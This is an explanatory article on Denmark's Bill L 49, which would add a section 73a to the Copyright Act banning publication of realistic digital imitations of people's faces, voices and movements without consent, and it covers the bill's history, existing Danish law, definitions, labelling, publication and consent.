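# Denmark's Bill L 49 on AI imitations of people's faces, voices and movements

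## What the bill proposes and how it came about

Bill L 49 would amend Denmark's Copyright Act to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of other people without their consent. Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced it on 8 October 2026 in the Folketing, Denmark's single-chamber parliament. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), a news agency report from the same day, says the ban would cover everyone's appearance and voice, and artists would get a further protection for their performances. Satire, parody and political or social criticism would stay legal unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). These rules originated in a July 2025 draft, which is among the parliament's papers as Folketinget's *Forslag til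 Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*. The Ministry of Culture put the general rule in a new section 73a of the Act and the artists' rule in a new section 65a. In that draft, the general rule also covers a person's movements, lasts until 50 years after the person's death and carries no criminal penalty. People would mainly use it to support requests that social media companies take imitations down.

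### The basic concepts

In 2021 the Danish video game streamer Marie Watson received one of her own holiday photos from an Instagram account she did not know. Somebody had digitally removed her clothes. She told her story to the Associated Press, whose report on the Danish plans appeared in Arab Times, among other places, as *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes* (2025). The picture was a deepfake, meaning a realistic image, video or sound recording, made or altered digitally, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The EU's AI Act also counts convincing fakes of objects, places and events as deepfakes. The Danish proposal covers only people, and in the proposed sections the ministry used the term "realistic digitally generated imitations", which has its own definition, instead of "deepfake".

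Copyright is an author's exclusive right to decide over a work, such as a novel, a song or a film. Under section 2 of the Danish Act, only the author may copy the work or make it available to the public, whether in its original or an altered form. Photographers have a similar right in their photographs under section 70. Nobody is the author of their own face, so a person in a picture usually has no copyright claim. The result can be arbitrary, as Stampe's experience shows. She told the news agency Ritzau, in a report carried by B.T., that somebody had turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She had taken the picture herself, so she may well have had a claim under section 70, but if a friend had taken it, any claim would have belonged to the friend.

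A neighbouring right is similar to copyright but protects something other than an author's work, such as an actor's performance or a record company's recording. Section 65 of the Danish Act gives performers the right to stop others from recording their performance of a work or making it available to the public. Performers cannot use it against somebody who merely sounds like them.

Personality rights protect a person's dignity, privacy or image. Everyone has them, whether or not they have created anything, and normally nobody can sell them.

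The proposed section 73a mixes these categories. It would be part of the Copyright Act, but Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*, a legal commentary on the proposal, points out that it requires no protected work or performance, unlike the Act's other provisions. It covers all natural persons, meaning people but not companies. Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the plan as new personality rights that make use of copyright law. Journalists have often simplified this. Euronews (2025), for example, reported that Denmark would give people copyright over their own likenesses. That is misleading, because the general protection doesn't turn a face into a work. Scholars also dispute whether the protection belongs in a copyright statute.

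### How a Danish bill becomes law

Civil servants in a ministry draft a Danish government bill and attach explanatory notes, which set out its purpose and comment on each provision. Danish courts give these notes great weight when they interpret a statute. The ministry then sends the draft to authorities, companies and organisations for comment. If the draft contains rules for online services, a 2015 EU directive also requires the government to notify the European Commission and normally to wait three months before adopting it.

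The minister introduces the bill in the Folketing only after this, and it then receives a number. The "L" stands for *lovforslag*, Danish for "bill", and the numbering restarts each session, so L 49 is the forty-ninth bill of the session that opened in October 2026.

The Danish constitution requires three readings of a bill. At the first, the parties debate the bill's principle, and a committee then normally examines it and sends the minister written questions. The second reading deals with amendments, and the third ends in the final vote. Under the Folketing's standing orders, at least 30 days must normally pass between introduction and that vote. The monarch must then give assent, and until that happens the bill has no legal force, however many parties support it. Kulturministeriet's *Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* from 2024, the last amendment to the Copyright Act, opens by stating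 that the Folketing has passed the law and King Frederik X has confirmed it.

The deepfake proposal was also affected by the constitutional rule that any bill the Folketing has not finally passed lapses at the end of the parliamentary year or when a general election takes place.

### What Danish law already offers

Suppose somebody uses clips of a teacher from her school's website to generate a video in which she appears to insult her pupils, then posts it anonymously. Danish law already gave her quite a few rules to rely on before section 73a was proposed, and the ministry lists them in the notes to the July 2025 draft.

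The closest fit is section 264 e of the Criminal Code, on identity abuse. It punishes anyone who, without right, uses information about somebody else, such as a name, a picture or a civil registration number, to pose improperly as them. It also punishes anyone who passes on material that uses such information to improperly manipulate how somebody comes across. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. When the government proposed the rule on manipulated material in the parliamentary year 2021–22, it mentioned deepfakes by name in its notes and gave an example that is nearly the same as the teacher's case. In the example, a victim's face is pasted into a video with sound, so that the victim seems to say something they never said.

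According to the 2021–22 notes, a manipulation may not be "improper", and so may escape punishment, even without consent, for instance when it stays in a purely private setting or is part of a parody, satire or work of art. Courts must consider the circumstances and freedom of expression. Section 264 e goes further for sexual material, because making it without right is an offence even if the maker shows it to nobody. Someone in Watson's position today would probably rely on this section.

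Section 264 d instead applies to anyone who, without right, passes on messages or pictures about someone's private affairs, or pictures of someone in circumstances that they can obviously expect to keep from the wider public. It is the classic provision against spreading intimate images. The maximum sentence is again six months, rising to three years in particularly aggravating circumstances, and the section also protects the dead. It would do little to help the teacher, because the video shows a classroom.

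She might have a stronger case for defamation. Section 267 punishes statements and acts likely to violate someone's honour with a fine or up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to two years under section 268 if a serious accusation is untrue, or if a mass medium spread the accusation and it is likely to do the victim considerable damage. If the person who made the video had used her face to obtain money, the general rule on fraud in section 279 could also apply.

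Under criminal law, identity abuse and defamation are matters for private prosecution, so the victim or the victim's lawyer has to bring and run the case, although the public prosecutor can in some cases take over at the victim's request. A court that finds a violation can also order the offender to delete the material or, if the offender no longer controls it, order whoever does. But the order comes only with a judgment, by which time the video may have been online for a year, and a court can hardly convict an account holder whom nobody can identify.

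Outside the Criminal Code, the teacher could turn to data protection law. An imitation of a voice or face is personal data if people can in practice identify the person from it, alone or together with other information. Anyone who processes personal data needs consent or another legal ground under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Violations can lead to a fine or, under the Danish Data Protection Act, up to six months in prison. But the rules do not apply where they would conflict with freedom of expression and information, so the teacher would have to argue about that balance from the start.

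Marketing rules are simpler and narrower, and don't help against an anonymous account that sells nothing. A business breaches good marketing practice if it uses a person's picture in its marketing without permission. The Consumer Ombudsman can order the business to stop, and courts can forbid the practice. A business that ignores them risks a fine or up to four months in prison. A separate order on radio and television advertising forbids advertisements that depict or refer to people without their prior permission.

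The last two items on the list are principles that no statute contains and that Danish courts developed from cases about photographs. The first is that nobody may use a person's picture commercially without permission, for which the ministry cites a Supreme Court judgment of 25 January 1965 about the actor Buster Larsen. The second is that well-known people may be entitled to compensation if the publication of their picture is an unlawful violation. The ministry's example is a judgment of 10 June 2010 about the television presenter Andrea Elisabeth Rudolph. What lawyers often call the "right to one's own image" is, in Denmark, a body of case law rather than one general rule with clear limits. A specialist can apply it, but a content moderator probably doesn't know it exists.

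Finally, article 50 of the AI Act requires those who use an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, but it does not give people the right to refuse to be imitated.

### The gap the government saw

The ministry acknowledged in the notes that Danish law already had rules on manipulated pictures, sound and video, and it presented section 73a as a supplement to them. It argued that easy tools now produce convincing fakes in minutes, that people share them very quickly, and that a fake can show a politician or civil servant saying the opposite of what they stand for. If that happens often enough, the ministry feared, people will stop believing genuine recordings too. Jakob Engel-Schmidt, the culture minister at the time, also told reporters in September 2025 that it is a danger to democracy if a politician cannot get a deepfake taken down, Arab Times reported.

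The ministry's notes to the July 2025 draft compare the proposed section 73a with existing law. Unlike the rule on identity abuse, section 73a does not require the manipulation to be improper or the person sharing it to have intent, so it also applies to someone who shares an imitation negligently or by accident. It carries no punishment, and the victim can seek only civil remedies such as compensation. Unlike the marketing rules, it also applies when nobody is trying to earn money. The teacher would have to show that the video is a realistic digital imitation of her, that somebody made it available to the public and that she did not consent. She would not have to prove a motive or damage to her reputation.

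The proposal connects with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the regulation on how online services must handle illegal content. Under the DSA, anyone can report illegal content to a hosting service, which must then decide what to do with it. The person reporting must explain why the content is unlawful, but the DSA doesn't list what is illegal. Other EU law and the law of each member state determine that. Danish politicians wanted to give people a law to cite in these reports. The parties behind the proposal wrote in their agreement, Kulturministeriet's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025), that the new rules should serve primarily to activate the platforms' duties under the DSA.

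The best-known example comes from the Danish Rights Alliance, which protects the rights of creative industries online and supports the bill. Thousands of users had shared AI clones of the voice of David Bateson, who voices the main character in the *Hitman* video games and has narrated Lego's English-language advertisements. According to Maria Fredenslund, the lawyer who directs the alliance, when it reported the clones, the platforms asked which regulation it was referring to. "We couldn't point to an exact regulation in Denmark," she said in The Republic's *Denmark eyes new law to protect citizens from AI deepfakes*, a longer version of the AP report.

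However, in January 2024, almost two years before that report, Piracy Monitor's *Deepfakes* (2024) reported that the Rights Alliance had recently helped Bateson get voice clones removed from TikTok and Facebook. The alliance also called such clones "illegal and a violation of rights" at the time. The two accounts can both be true, because a platform may remove a clone as a courtesy, or for breaking its own terms, without accepting that any law requires it to. But Bateson's case then shows that the alliance had to argue without a clear rule to rely on, not that the clones stayed online because there was no such rule. Bateson also had a professional organisation supporting him, which the teacher does not.

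Some Danish lawyers doubt that there was much of a gap in the law. In a set of lecture slides, the law professor Sten Schaumburg Mueller describes deepfakes as "well regulated", meaning that a fair number of rules already apply and that deepfakes are to a large extent unlawful and often criminal. He sees enforcement as the problem, because anonymous deepfakes are hard to trace and therefore hard to prosecute. On this view, another prohibition changes little, since the people who break it remain just as hard to find.

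Section 73a doesn't depend on finding that person, because it is meant to be used against the platform, which everybody can find. But platforms may not respond to legal notices. Tech Policy Press' *Denmark Leads EU Push to Copyright Faces in Fight Against Deepfakes* reports that the experts interviewed in Denmark all said takedown requests to large platforms such as Instagram and TikTok rarely work. One of them, Ask Hesby Holm, who heads the organisation Digital Accountability, nevertheless found the copyright route interesting, because artists have had more success than ordinary citizens in getting infringing material removed. He also thought the DSA's provisions on removal were unclear, and gave examples of platforms, such as Google, that had not acted promptly on complaints.

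The government's case is therefore narrower than it suggested in speeches, but still reasonable. Existing law is probably enough to establish that the teacher was wronged. But each existing rule requires someone to weigh impropriety, honour or freedom of expression, and a moderator with a long queue of reports has little reason to weigh them in her favour. A rule about likeness and consent requires less of this judgement, though how much less depends on the satire exception, which brings some of it back.

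### From the 2025 agreement to L 49

Nine parties made the political agreement on 26 June 2025: the three then in government (the Social Democrats, the liberal party Venstre and the Moderates), together with the Denmark Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Conservative People's Party, the Red-Green Alliance, the Social Liberals and the Alternative. They ranged from the left to the national-conservative right and held a large majority in the Folketing. Liberal Alliance and the Danish People's Party, which also had seats, were not part of the agreement, although early press coverage said it had the support of "all major parties". Engel-Schmidt called the plan an "unequivocal signal" to citizens that they have the right to their own body, voice and facial features, Euronews reported. Media around the world covered the plan within days.

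The agreement, barely two pages long, sets out the two protections, one for everybody and one for artists. People who spread an imitation would not face fines or prison, but a court could award compensation under the ordinary rules. Platforms that neglect their duties under the DSA could be fined, as the DSA already provides. The rules would apply only in Denmark, so content that a platform had taken down there could remain visible from other countries. The parties acknowledged this limit, but it got less attention in the press. They also made the plan conditional on its compatibility with EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights. They expected the government to introduce a bill in the winter of 2025–26.

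The government ended up producing three texts, with three different starting dates.

| Version | Where it went | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 draft | Public consultation, 7 July to 21 August 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
| Notified draft | European Commission, 31 October 2025 | 1 July 2026 |
| L 49 | The Folketing, 8 October 2026 | Around 1 January 2027 (the minister's hope) |

The consultation dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on Bill amending Copyright Act*, a record in a database of technology regulation. AEPO-ARTIS, a European association of performers' organisations, has an unofficial English translation of the text on its website, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). On 14 October 2025 the parliament's Culture Committee received a question, recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), that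 asked the minister, Engel-Schmidt, to answer the copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz, who had written that Denmark had the right idea but the wrong legal framework.

On 31 October the government sent its revised text to Brussels as notification 2025/0654/DK. The three-month wait that followed probably explains the later starting date, because it ran to about the beginning of February and would have left less than two months for three readings and royal assent before 31 March. The notified draft also added a transitional rule, under which many of the amendments would apply only to agreements made after the law takes effect.

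In November 2025 the AP reported that the bill would probably pass early the next year, and Engel-Schmidt said that several other EU members, including France and Ireland, had shown interest in it. In January 2026 Karttunen still expected the rules to take effect in July. The Commission responded to the notification on 3 February. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* calls the response an opinion, while *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from IP Helpdesk, an EU advice service for businesses, refers to it as comments. "Comments" is more exact, because the response was made under article 5(2) of the 2015 directive, which obliges a government to take the Commission's comments into account as far as possible but does not let the Commission block a draft.

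Denmark held a general election in 2026, and because unfinished bills lapse at an election, the proposal had to be reintroduced in the new Folketing. On 1 June, a month before the rules were due to take effect, IP Helpdesk was still describing the act as a draft. By the autumn, Zenia Stampe had succeeded Engel-Schmidt as culture minister. Her party, the Social Liberals, had signed the 2025 agreement while in opposition, and she took up the proposal at the start of the new parliamentary year. She cited her own experience and that of Karsten Hønge, a Socialist People's Party politician whose likeness had appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland, as her reasons.

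Ritzau reported on the morning of Thursday 8 October 2026 that Stampe was introducing the bill that day, and Euronews and Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026) carried the news on the same date. Some accounts place the introduction in November, but that date can at most refer to a later stage of the procedure. Stampe hoped the law could take effect at the turn of the year, which left the Folketing less than three months for committee work and all three readings.

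Commentators have begun to write as if the bill had already passed. Olson (2026) calls the proposal a law in the title of *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* and a "new deepfake regime" in the summary. The intellectual property firm Zacco sponsored the article, which is dated 7 December. A headline is poor evidence of a parliamentary vote, and the last step the press clearly documents is the bill's introduction on 8 October. As of early December 2026, L 49 is best treated as a pending bill.

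## What counts as a realistic digital imitation

The ban in section 73a is a single sentence, and most of its meaning comes from the explanatory notes. The notified draft, available in English as *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, forbids making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a natural person's personal physical characteristics available to the general public without that person's consent. The Danish sentence in the July 2025 draft has the same content. The definitions below come from the notes to the notified draft, and L 49 may differ from them in places. For instance, B.T. called the imitations in L 49 *virkelighedstro* ("true to reality"), while the July 2025 draft has *virkelighedsnære* ("close to reality"), though the difference may just be the reporter's choice of word.

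### Any digital tool is enough

The ministry defined "digitally generated" broadly, as everything generated using technological means. That includes artificial intelligence and much simpler editing tools, so somebody who pastes the teacher's face into a video by hand is in the same position as somebody who types a prompt. This seems right, because the damage to her is the same and a moderator looking at the finished video usually can't know which tool produced it.

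But the definition is broad. An ordinary phone photo is also realistic and produced by technological means, so the word "imitation" must be what excludes it, and the ministry did not define that word separately. The ministry's explanation of "realistic" helps a little, because it requires a risk that people will confuse the imitation with an actual representation of the person. A genuine recording already is an actual representation, so it carries no such risk.

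Altered recordings are harder to classify. The ministry clearly wanted to include some of them, because it mentioned the manipulation of existing video, sound and images as part of the problem. Stampe's profile picture and Watson's holiday photo would both be easy to classify.

If a photographer brightens the teacher's portrait, removes a spot from her chin and posts it without asking her, section 73a could apply on a literal reading. The picture is digital, she is recognisable, everybody would take it for an untouched photograph, and the section does not require harm or impropriety. A court would probably not go that far, because the portrait still shows how she looked when she sat for it. If the photographer makes her look 20 kilos heavier or puts a bottle in her hand, the picture shows something that never existed, and the case for calling it an imitation is much stronger. The limit presumably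 lies somewhere between these edits, but the ministry did not specify where.

### Face, voice and movements

In the political agreement that Kulturministeriet published in 2025, the nine parties gave "appearance, voice, etc." as examples of personal characteristics. The ministry added movements in the notes and kept the "etc.", so the list is still not exhaustive.

The ministry described these characteristics as traits that distinguish a person and are unique to that individual. It seems to have meant recognisable rather than strictly unique, since it added that the traits must make a person recognisable to a degree that is likely to cause confusion. A literal uniqueness requirement would exclude many people, including identical twins, who share a face, and people whose voices few listeners could tell apart.

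The characteristics must also be physical. The section therefore does not cover an invented quotation in plain text, however damaging, or a chatbot that copies an author's writing style. It also does not cover company names or trademarks.

One characteristic can be enough if it would cause confusion by itself. The ministry's example is a reproduction of "certain characteristic voices". This largely settles whether a cloned voice over a different face can count. If somebody put David Bateson's cloned voice on a video of another man, Bateson could argue that the voice alone makes listeners think of him. The other man may also have a claim if the video is a manipulated recording in which he seems to say things he never said.

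The word "characteristic" could be a problem for people with ordinary voices. Few people outside a school would recognise a teacher there from a cloned voice alone. Far more of them would believe it was her if the clip gave her name and mentioned her class. The ministry did not explain whether a caption can make up for an unremarkable voice. It would be odd if it couldn't, since impersonators often supply the name so that people make the connection.

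The ministry gave no example of a movement that would be enough on its own. A comedian's famous walk might be enough if people recognised it on a figure whose face they couldn't see. But the footage would also have to look real, and it is hard to think of many cases that meet both conditions.

### Realism means a risk of confusion

Section 73a uses only the word "realistic" for this requirement. In the notes, the ministry explained that the imitation must closely resemble reality, and that the test is whether it creates a likelihood of confusion with an actual representation of the person. Danish courts would probably apply this test even though it is missing from the section, given the weight they attach to explanatory notes.

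For the video of the teacher to meet the test, viewers must be likely both to recognise her and to think the footage is genuine. She doesn't have to find anyone who was fooled.

It is less clear whose impression decides. "Likelihood of confusion" is familiar from trade mark law, where courts imagine an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. The ministry's notes describe no equivalent person. The relevant viewers can hardly be the Danish public as a whole, because section 73a covers everybody and most people are unknown to the public. For the teacher, they are presumably her pupils, their parents and her colleagues.

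How carefully these viewers are supposed to look also matters. When it discussed satire, the ministry pointed out that people often watch videos on social media without sound, or hear the sound without seeing the picture. This suggests a casual viewer rather than someone who examines each frame. If courts use the same viewer to judge realism, small technical flaws won't keep an imitation from counting as realistic.

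### How well people recognise fakes

Experiments suggest that most competent fakes would pass this test. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) examined both parts of the Danish definition in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. In one task, participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was an AI clone of that speaker, they thought it was the same person about 80% of the time. In another task, they judged whether a voice was real or AI-generated. They recognised the AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

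People did even worse with faces in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Katie Gray and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 664 participants. Without training, people with ordinary abilities identified 31% of the synthetic faces as synthetic, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 41%. Random guessing would have averaged 50%. Five minutes of training in common rendering mistakes raised the two groups' scores to 51% and 64%.

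The synthetic faces in that experiment did not depict real people, so it can't show how well pupils would spot a fake of their own teacher. People who know a face well may do better. But the participants in both experiments knew that some of the material was artificial and were looking for it, whereas people on social media usually aren't. The generators have also improved since then.

If most viewers can't tell imitations from real recordings, almost any decent clone would count as realistic. Lawyers would then argue about context, such as a label or an obviously invented setting, instead of technical quality.

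The ministry predicted in its introduction that it would soon be impossible to tell genuine material from manipulated material. Once everybody knows this, a platform could argue that sensible viewers no longer believe any video without confirmation, so none of them is likely to be confused. A court should reject that argument, because it would weaken the protection as the fakes got better. But rejecting it would be easier if the ministry had said who the viewer is.

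### The AI Act's definition of a deep fake

The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Danish definition is similar at its core, since both depend on content falsely appearing genuine.

Mondaq's *DK proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics* calls the Danish definition broader than the AI Act's because it includes anything generated by technological means. The Danish definition does cover more tools. A face swap made by hand in an ordinary photo editor can be a realistic digital imitation under the Danish rule, while the AI Act's duty to disclose deep fakes applies only to people who use an AI system. But section 73a would not cover a fake video of an explosion at Copenhagen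 Airport with no recognisable person in it, which could be a deep fake under the AI Act.

IP Helpdesk treats "realistic digital imitation" as another name for a deepfake, which it describes as AI-generated or AI-altered content. This description leaves out manual editing, which the Danish ministry deliberately included.

The AI Act also exempts providers of AI systems from marking output in a machine-readable way if the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the material. A similar exception in section 73a would solve most of the problem with the retouched portrait, but the ministry did not include one.

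### When the video has a label

The AI Act and the notified draft differ most in how they treat labels. The AI Act requires deep fakes to carry a label, and the content still counts as a deep fake once labelled. Under the notified draft, a label can keep content from legally counting as a realistic imitation, because viewers who read the label are less likely to be confused.

The Danish Rights Alliance worries that a label could take content outside the protection for this reason. If somebody made a convincing nude video of the teacher and wrote "made with AI" across the bottom, the video would deceive nobody, but she would hardly be better off. The person who posted it may even have added the label to comply with EU law. She could still turn to the Criminal Code's rule on identity abuse, but section 73a was supposed to give her something simpler to show a platform.

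The notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* differ on whether a clear label takes an imitation outside the ban. In the general part, the ministry wrote that a clearly labelled imitation will "not immediately" cause enough confusion to fall under the ban. "Not immediately" is probably a literal translation of a Danish expression that means something like "not on the face of it", so the passage sets out a presumption that allows exceptions. In the comments on the individual provision, the ministry was more cautious and wrote only that it assumes confusion is less likely when there is a clear label. But in its discussion of satire, it wrote that clearly marked imitations can be assumed to pose no risk that requires intervention, and that the protection will therefore not cover them. A platform that wants to leave the teacher's video up could rely on the satire passage, while her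 lawyer could rely on the comments on the provision.

All three passages require the label to be clear, which will exclude many labels. A hashtag below the video probably isn't enough if most people never read the description, and neither is a written notice on a clip that people mainly listen to. Labels also disappear when somebody crops a video or records it from a screen. Anyone who then posts the unlabelled copy would be publishing a realistic imitation, even if the original post was lawful.

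The ministry has a reason for giving labels some effect. It had to explain why the ban is compatible with freedom of expression under article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and one of its main arguments was that the ban goes no further than necessary because it covers only imitations that people could confuse with reality. If section 73a also covered imitations that fool nobody, the government would need another justification. It could find one quite easily for sexual material, which can harm privacy and dignity even when nobody is deceived, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on a labelled video in which a historian makes a dead prime minister read out his own letters.

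The Rights Alliance has identified a real weakness, but it comes from basing the protection on confusion. Rewording the notes to make a label only one factor among several would help in borderline cases, though it would do little for a victim whose video carries a large, obvious label.

### Impressionists, lookalikes and portraits

An impressionist who imitates the prime minister on stage is outside the ban, because the imitation is not digital. The ministry said this explicitly only about the performers' protection, giving the example of a live concert by a band that looks or sounds like another one. But section 73a also requires digital generation, so live impressions should fall outside it too.

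The case is less clear when somebody films the impressionist and uploads the clip, because the file is digital and a really good impression might fool people who only hear the sound. The better reading is that the camera only recorded an imitation a person had already made. The ministry also wrote, again about performers, that it did not intend to restrict legitimate cover recordings. But if the impressionist runs the recording through a voice filter to sound more like the original, a digital tool has produced part of the likeness and the ban could apply.

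A photograph of a human lookalike is outside section 73a for the same reason as the stage act, although the marketing rules may apply if a company uses it in an advertisement. An AI-generated face that resembles a real person by chance is a more difficult case. For example, a publisher might generate a smiling teacher for a textbook cover who looks exactly like a real teacher in Aalborg.

In copyright law, someone who independently writes the same melody as another composer has not copied it. The word "imitation" suggests a similar rule here, since it is hard to imitate a person you have never seen. But the ministry did not require the maker to have used the person's pictures or recordings, and it wrote that section 73a also applies to unintentional sharing. The real teacher could therefore argue that only the resemblance counts. This would be harsh on the publisher, who had no practical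 way to check whether the face matched a real person's.

The ministry excluded digitally generated drawings and paintings, even lifelike ones, because people can see that they are not reality. How insulting they are makes no difference, because section 73a protects people against false evidence about themselves. It would not cover an AI-generated oil painting of the teacher drunk in front of her class, but it would cover a flattering fake photograph of her receiving an award.

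### Elves, aliens and video game characters

According to the notes, an imitation that shows a person as a fantasy being is generally outside the ban, because people are unlikely to confuse it with reality. But this depends on how obvious the departure from reality is. The ministry contrasted subtle features, such as discreet fangs or elven ears, with an alien that has some of the person's traits and with an otherwise realistic figure that has neon green skin and pink eyes. It did not state the outcome for each, but the contrast fairly clearly implies that giving the teacher slightly pointed ears would not make the video of her lawful.

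The ban in section 73a also does not cover an imitation that appears in what is explicitly a recognisable fantasy world, apparently even if it reproduces the face perfectly. A lifelike copy of the teacher riding a dragon would therefore be allowed, at least under this section.

Video Games Europe, the video game industry's European trade association, objected that developers would have to assess every character model, animation and voice line. The exception for fantasy worlds removes part of this burden, but it is of little use to studios whose games are meant to look real, such as a football game or a crime story set in a real city.

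The confusion test should help these studios more, because players know that the character on the screen is not a recording of a real person. However, footage from the military game *Arma 3* has circulated online as supposed footage of real wars, and a short clip of a lifelike character could mislead people in the same way. It would then make sense to hold the person who posted the clip responsible instead of the studio, because the game itself did not cause the confusion. The notes to the notified draft don't deal with this situation.

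For most characters, the assessment is also less work than the objection suggests. Studios normally know whose face they scanned and whose voice they recorded, and they already need contracts with these people. The remaining problem is accidental resemblance, which the textbook publisher also faces, but a studio has to consider it for every character in the game. Section 86a in the notified draft makes this harder because it extends the general protection to all natural persons, including foreign nationals. Some games also let players design their own characters, and some players will use these tools to recreate a celebrity or a classmate.

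The ministry's estimate of the costs for business is the closest thing to an answer in the notified draft, but it isn't a very good one. The ministry expected the financial cost to be limited. It described the administrative impact as limited in the running text but entered "None" in the summary table. It did not explain either assessment or mention games. A sentence in the notes stating that accidental resemblance is not imitation would meet most of the industry's objection. It would not reduce the teacher's protection, since the person who made the video of her knew whom they were copying.

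## Publication, consent and who is protected

Section 73a forbids only making an imitation available to the public without consent, so a pupil who makes the video of the teacher on his own laptop and shows it to nobody does not break it. Both 2025 drafts have this limit, and B.T. reported that Stampe also presented L 49 as a ban on sharing. The more detailed rules below come from the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, and its notes.

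The ministry explained in the notes on the performers' protection that it thought the harm came from publication, not from production alone. That is doubtful for sexual material, since a woman who learns that a colleague keeps nude fakes of her on his phone has good reason to feel wronged. But the Criminal Code's rule on identity abuse already covers making such material.

### Who "the public" is

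The notified draft takes the meaning of "making available to the public" from section 2(3) and (4) of the Copyright Act. Those paragraphs cover publicly distributing or showing copies and publicly performing a work. They also cover putting material where members of the public can access it when and where they choose, which includes an ordinary upload. The teacher would have to show that people could open the video, but not that anyone did.

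By contrast, the ministry gives a private party as an example of the private sphere. A company's Christmas party could count as public, because section 2(4) also treats a performance in a business for a larger group as public.

The ministry did not discuss the many imitations that circulate in between, in chats and closed groups. In copyright law, a group's privacy setting doesn't determine whether sharing something there counts as public. Danish lawyers traditionally ask whether family, friendship or similar ties connect the members, and the EU's Court of Justice asks whether the material can reach an indeterminate and fairly large number of people. A chat between six friends is private under both tests, while a closed Facebook group with 4,000 members who have mostly never met is almost certainly public.

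The teacher's pupils probably have a class chat with about 25 members who all know each other, and a court could well find it private. Yet its members are the people most likely to recognise her, and their opinion of her matters a great deal for her work. Copyright law can usually disregard such a small audience because it does an author little harm, but a person's reputation can suffer badly in front of 25 people. The rule on identity abuse could still help her because it doesn't require publication, although a purely private setting may count in the pupil's favour there too.

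Forwarding makes this worse. If each pupil sends the video to one other small chat, the whole school may see it within days even though no one sent it to "the public". A court might add the recipients together, but the ministry's notes contain no instruction to do so. The ministry should have dealt with pupils' chats, because they are an obvious place for this kind of video.

### Passing on somebody else's fake

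Anyone who downloads the video and reposts it also makes it available to the public. The Court of Justice decided a similar copyright question in *Renckhoff* in 2018. A German school had posted a pupil's presentation on its website, including a photograph the pupil had found on a travel site. The court held that the school needed the photographer's permission even though anyone could already see the photograph on the travel site. A Danish court would probably reason the same way under section 73a, since the ministry borrowed the concept from copyright law.

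The law on links is less certain. In *GS Media* (2016), the same court held that someone who links to unlawfully published material without seeking profit infringes copyright only if they knew, or should have known, that it was unlawful. If a Danish court followed this ruling, knowledge would be relevant to links, although the ministry did not want section 73a to depend on it. This may not matter much for the teacher, because a link stops working once the platform removes the original post.

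The fourth paragraph of section 73a in the notified draft lets news organisations reproduce imitations that are already available if this is a natural and necessary part of reporting on current events, but not merely for illustration or entertainment. A local newspaper reporting that pupils were bullying teachers with fake videos could probably describe the videos but would have trouble explaining why readers needed to watch them. It would have a stronger case for showing a fake that had moved the stock market. The July 2025 draft, *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act*, has no such exception.

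### Companies that make AI tools

A company that sells a voice-cloning program doesn't publish what its customers make with it, because each finished clip goes only to the customer who ordered it. Section 73a therefore does not oblige the company to check whose voice the customer uploaded. The company would be responsible only for what it publishes itself, such as a clone of David Bateson's voice in a demonstration on its front page.

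A harder case is a website with a ready-made "Bateson" voice that reads out whatever a visitor types. Strictly speaking, the imitation doesn't exist until the visitor types something, and then only that visitor hears it. On this view, the company offers the public a means of imitating Bateson, which section 73a does not forbid. But anyone can hear the imitation whenever they like, which closely resembles the situation in section 2(4). Bateson's argument seems slightly stronger, and it would be much stronger if the site also had a preview clip that anyone could play.

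The Copyright Act already lets courts act against tools that people have primarily used to produce or exploit unlawful copies. The ministry wrote that this power may extend to section 73a. Courts could then use it against a program built to imitate one person, but hardly against a general image generator that people mostly use for other things.

### Neither intent nor negligence is necessary

Section 73a also covers accidental sharing, so a publication can break it even if the person who shared it did nothing blameworthy. If a colleague believes the video of the teacher is genuine and posts it with an angry comment, the post is as unlawful as the pupil's. This is sensible when deciding whether to remove a post, because a moderator can see the post but not what the colleague believed.

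Section 83 of the Copyright Act lets injured parties claim compensation from anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes certain provisions. The ministry added the performers' protection to those provisions but left out section 73a, and referred people seeking compensation under 73a to the civil courts instead. Under the general Danish law of damages, the teacher would normally have to show at least negligence, so the colleague might have to delete the post without owing her compensation.

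The ministry also had to amend the Act's penalty provision so that breaches of the new section 73a would not be fined. Section 76 currently punishes intentional or grossly negligent breaches of "sections 72 to 75", which would have included the new section. The notified draft replaces that range with a list that omits section 73a.

### What counts as consent

Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. This closely follows the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The person must agree specifically to publication, so a man who lets a company record and clone his voice has not yet agreed that anybody may publish audio made with the clone.

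The ministry did not require a written agreement, so a spoken yes can be enough. Silence does not count as consent, and neither does posting your own holiday pictures online. A sentence deep in an app's terms that lets the company use customers' faces "for any purpose" would probably not count either, because it is not specific and most customers don't know about it. If the teacher's school made her job conditional on letting it clone her for online lessons, the school would have trouble arguing that her consent was voluntary.

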